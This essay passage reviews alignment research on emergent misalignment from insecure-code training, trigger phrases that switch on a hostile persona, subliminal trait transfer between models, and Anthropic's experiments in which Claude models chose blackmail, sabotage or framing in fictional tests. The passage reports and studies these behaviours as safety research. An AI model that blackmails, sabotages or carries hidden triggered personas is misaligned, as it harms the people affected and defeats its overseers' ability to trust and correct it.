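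Retraining a misaligned model can look easy. Wang and colleagues took a version of GPT-4o that had become misaligned after training on insecure code, and trained it on about 120 secure-code answers. Afterwards, 0.1% of its answers were misaligned. When they used a similar amount of correct health advice instead, the figure was 0.5%.

These figures come from ordinary questions. Dubiński and colleagues also asked for answers in the form of computer code. After they retrained a misaligned GPT-4o on 10,000 helpful conversations, only 0.41% of its answers in this form were misaligned. The rate was much higher when good and bad data were mixed from the start. GPT-4o trained on 20% insecure code and 80% helpful conversations seemed safe on ordinary questions, but 22.3% of its answers were misaligned when it was asked to write them as code. A developer who didn't know which examples had caused the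 problem would have little chance of guessing this cue.

Looking inside the model might give an earlier warning. Wang and colleagues found that the toxic persona became more active when only 5% of the training data were bad, although the model still passed every behavioural test. Misaligned answers appeared only once bad health advice made up 25% of the data, or insecure code 75%.

### Training on reasons

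The remedies described so far are meant to contain the effects of bad training. Anthropic has also tried to make good conduct more robust. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with Claude Sonnet 4, which misbehaved in 22% of fictional tests that gave it an opportunity to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. Training on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting a similar temptation reduced the rate only to 15%. When the examples also included the ethical reasons for resisting, the rate fell to about 3%.

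The researchers needed far less data when they used conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives advice. Although these were much less like the tests, 3 million tokens of them worked as well as 85 million tokens of the examples with reasons. The explanations had to be good, since misbehaviour rose from about 1% to 19% when the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's statement of its values. In separate experiments, training on documents about those values and stories about admirable AI systems cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%.

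However, Anthropic's interpretability team has written, in an update on its priorities, that alignment training often generalises poorly. Kutasov and colleagues' results partly support that view, because training on scenarios close to the tests improved the test scores much more than it improved behaviour elsewhere. Their training on advice and stories did carry over, at least to the situations they measured. But they did not then train these models on hostile behaviour, so their results can't show whether the good reasons a model has learned would survive such training. In the one related test, Tice and colleagues found that documents about well-behaved AI did not protect a model from emergent misalignment.

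### A separate model for the adversary

A developer can avoid much of this by never training the assistant on hostile conduct. It could fine-tune one copy of a model on attack records and use a second, unchanged copy for defensive work. The defensive copy would query the other about what an attacker might do before acting, and the hostile training would not change the defensive copy's weights.

A single model with a switch would be cheaper to build. Su and colleagues trained models on 500 hostile answers that followed a trigger phrase and 500 harmless ones that did not. The models showed the hostile character when the phrase appeared and stayed close to normal otherwise. But prompts that suited a character's outlook could also bring it out without the trigger, a weakness Dubiński and colleagues also found in inoculation. A switch in the model's structure might be more reliable than one in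 the prompt. Anthropic's *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* describes a method that confines knowledge with both harmless and dangerous uses to modules that developers can turn on or off. The method is meant to control what a model knows, and a hostile disposition may be harder to confine than knowledge.

Two separate models still have to communicate. If the adversary model writes freely, its text could manipulate the assistant or lead it to continue in the same style. The assistant could accept only a probability for each route into the network, but this would leave out any route that nobody had listed.

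Developers would also have to keep the adversary model's output out of the assistant's later training. Removing openly hostile passages might not be enough, because one model can pass traits to another through hidden signals in training data, an effect called subliminal learning. Tan and colleagues found early signs that inoculation can block this effect.

The company would also own a model trained to attack, and would have to keep it away from real systems and prevent its theft. The Claude models that broke into outside organisations during security tests had no hostile training. Keeping the adversary model separate from the assistant also doesn't make its forecasts more accurate. If hostile training turns the adversary model into a caricature of a real attacker, the assistant will keep its own values but prepare for the wrong attacks.
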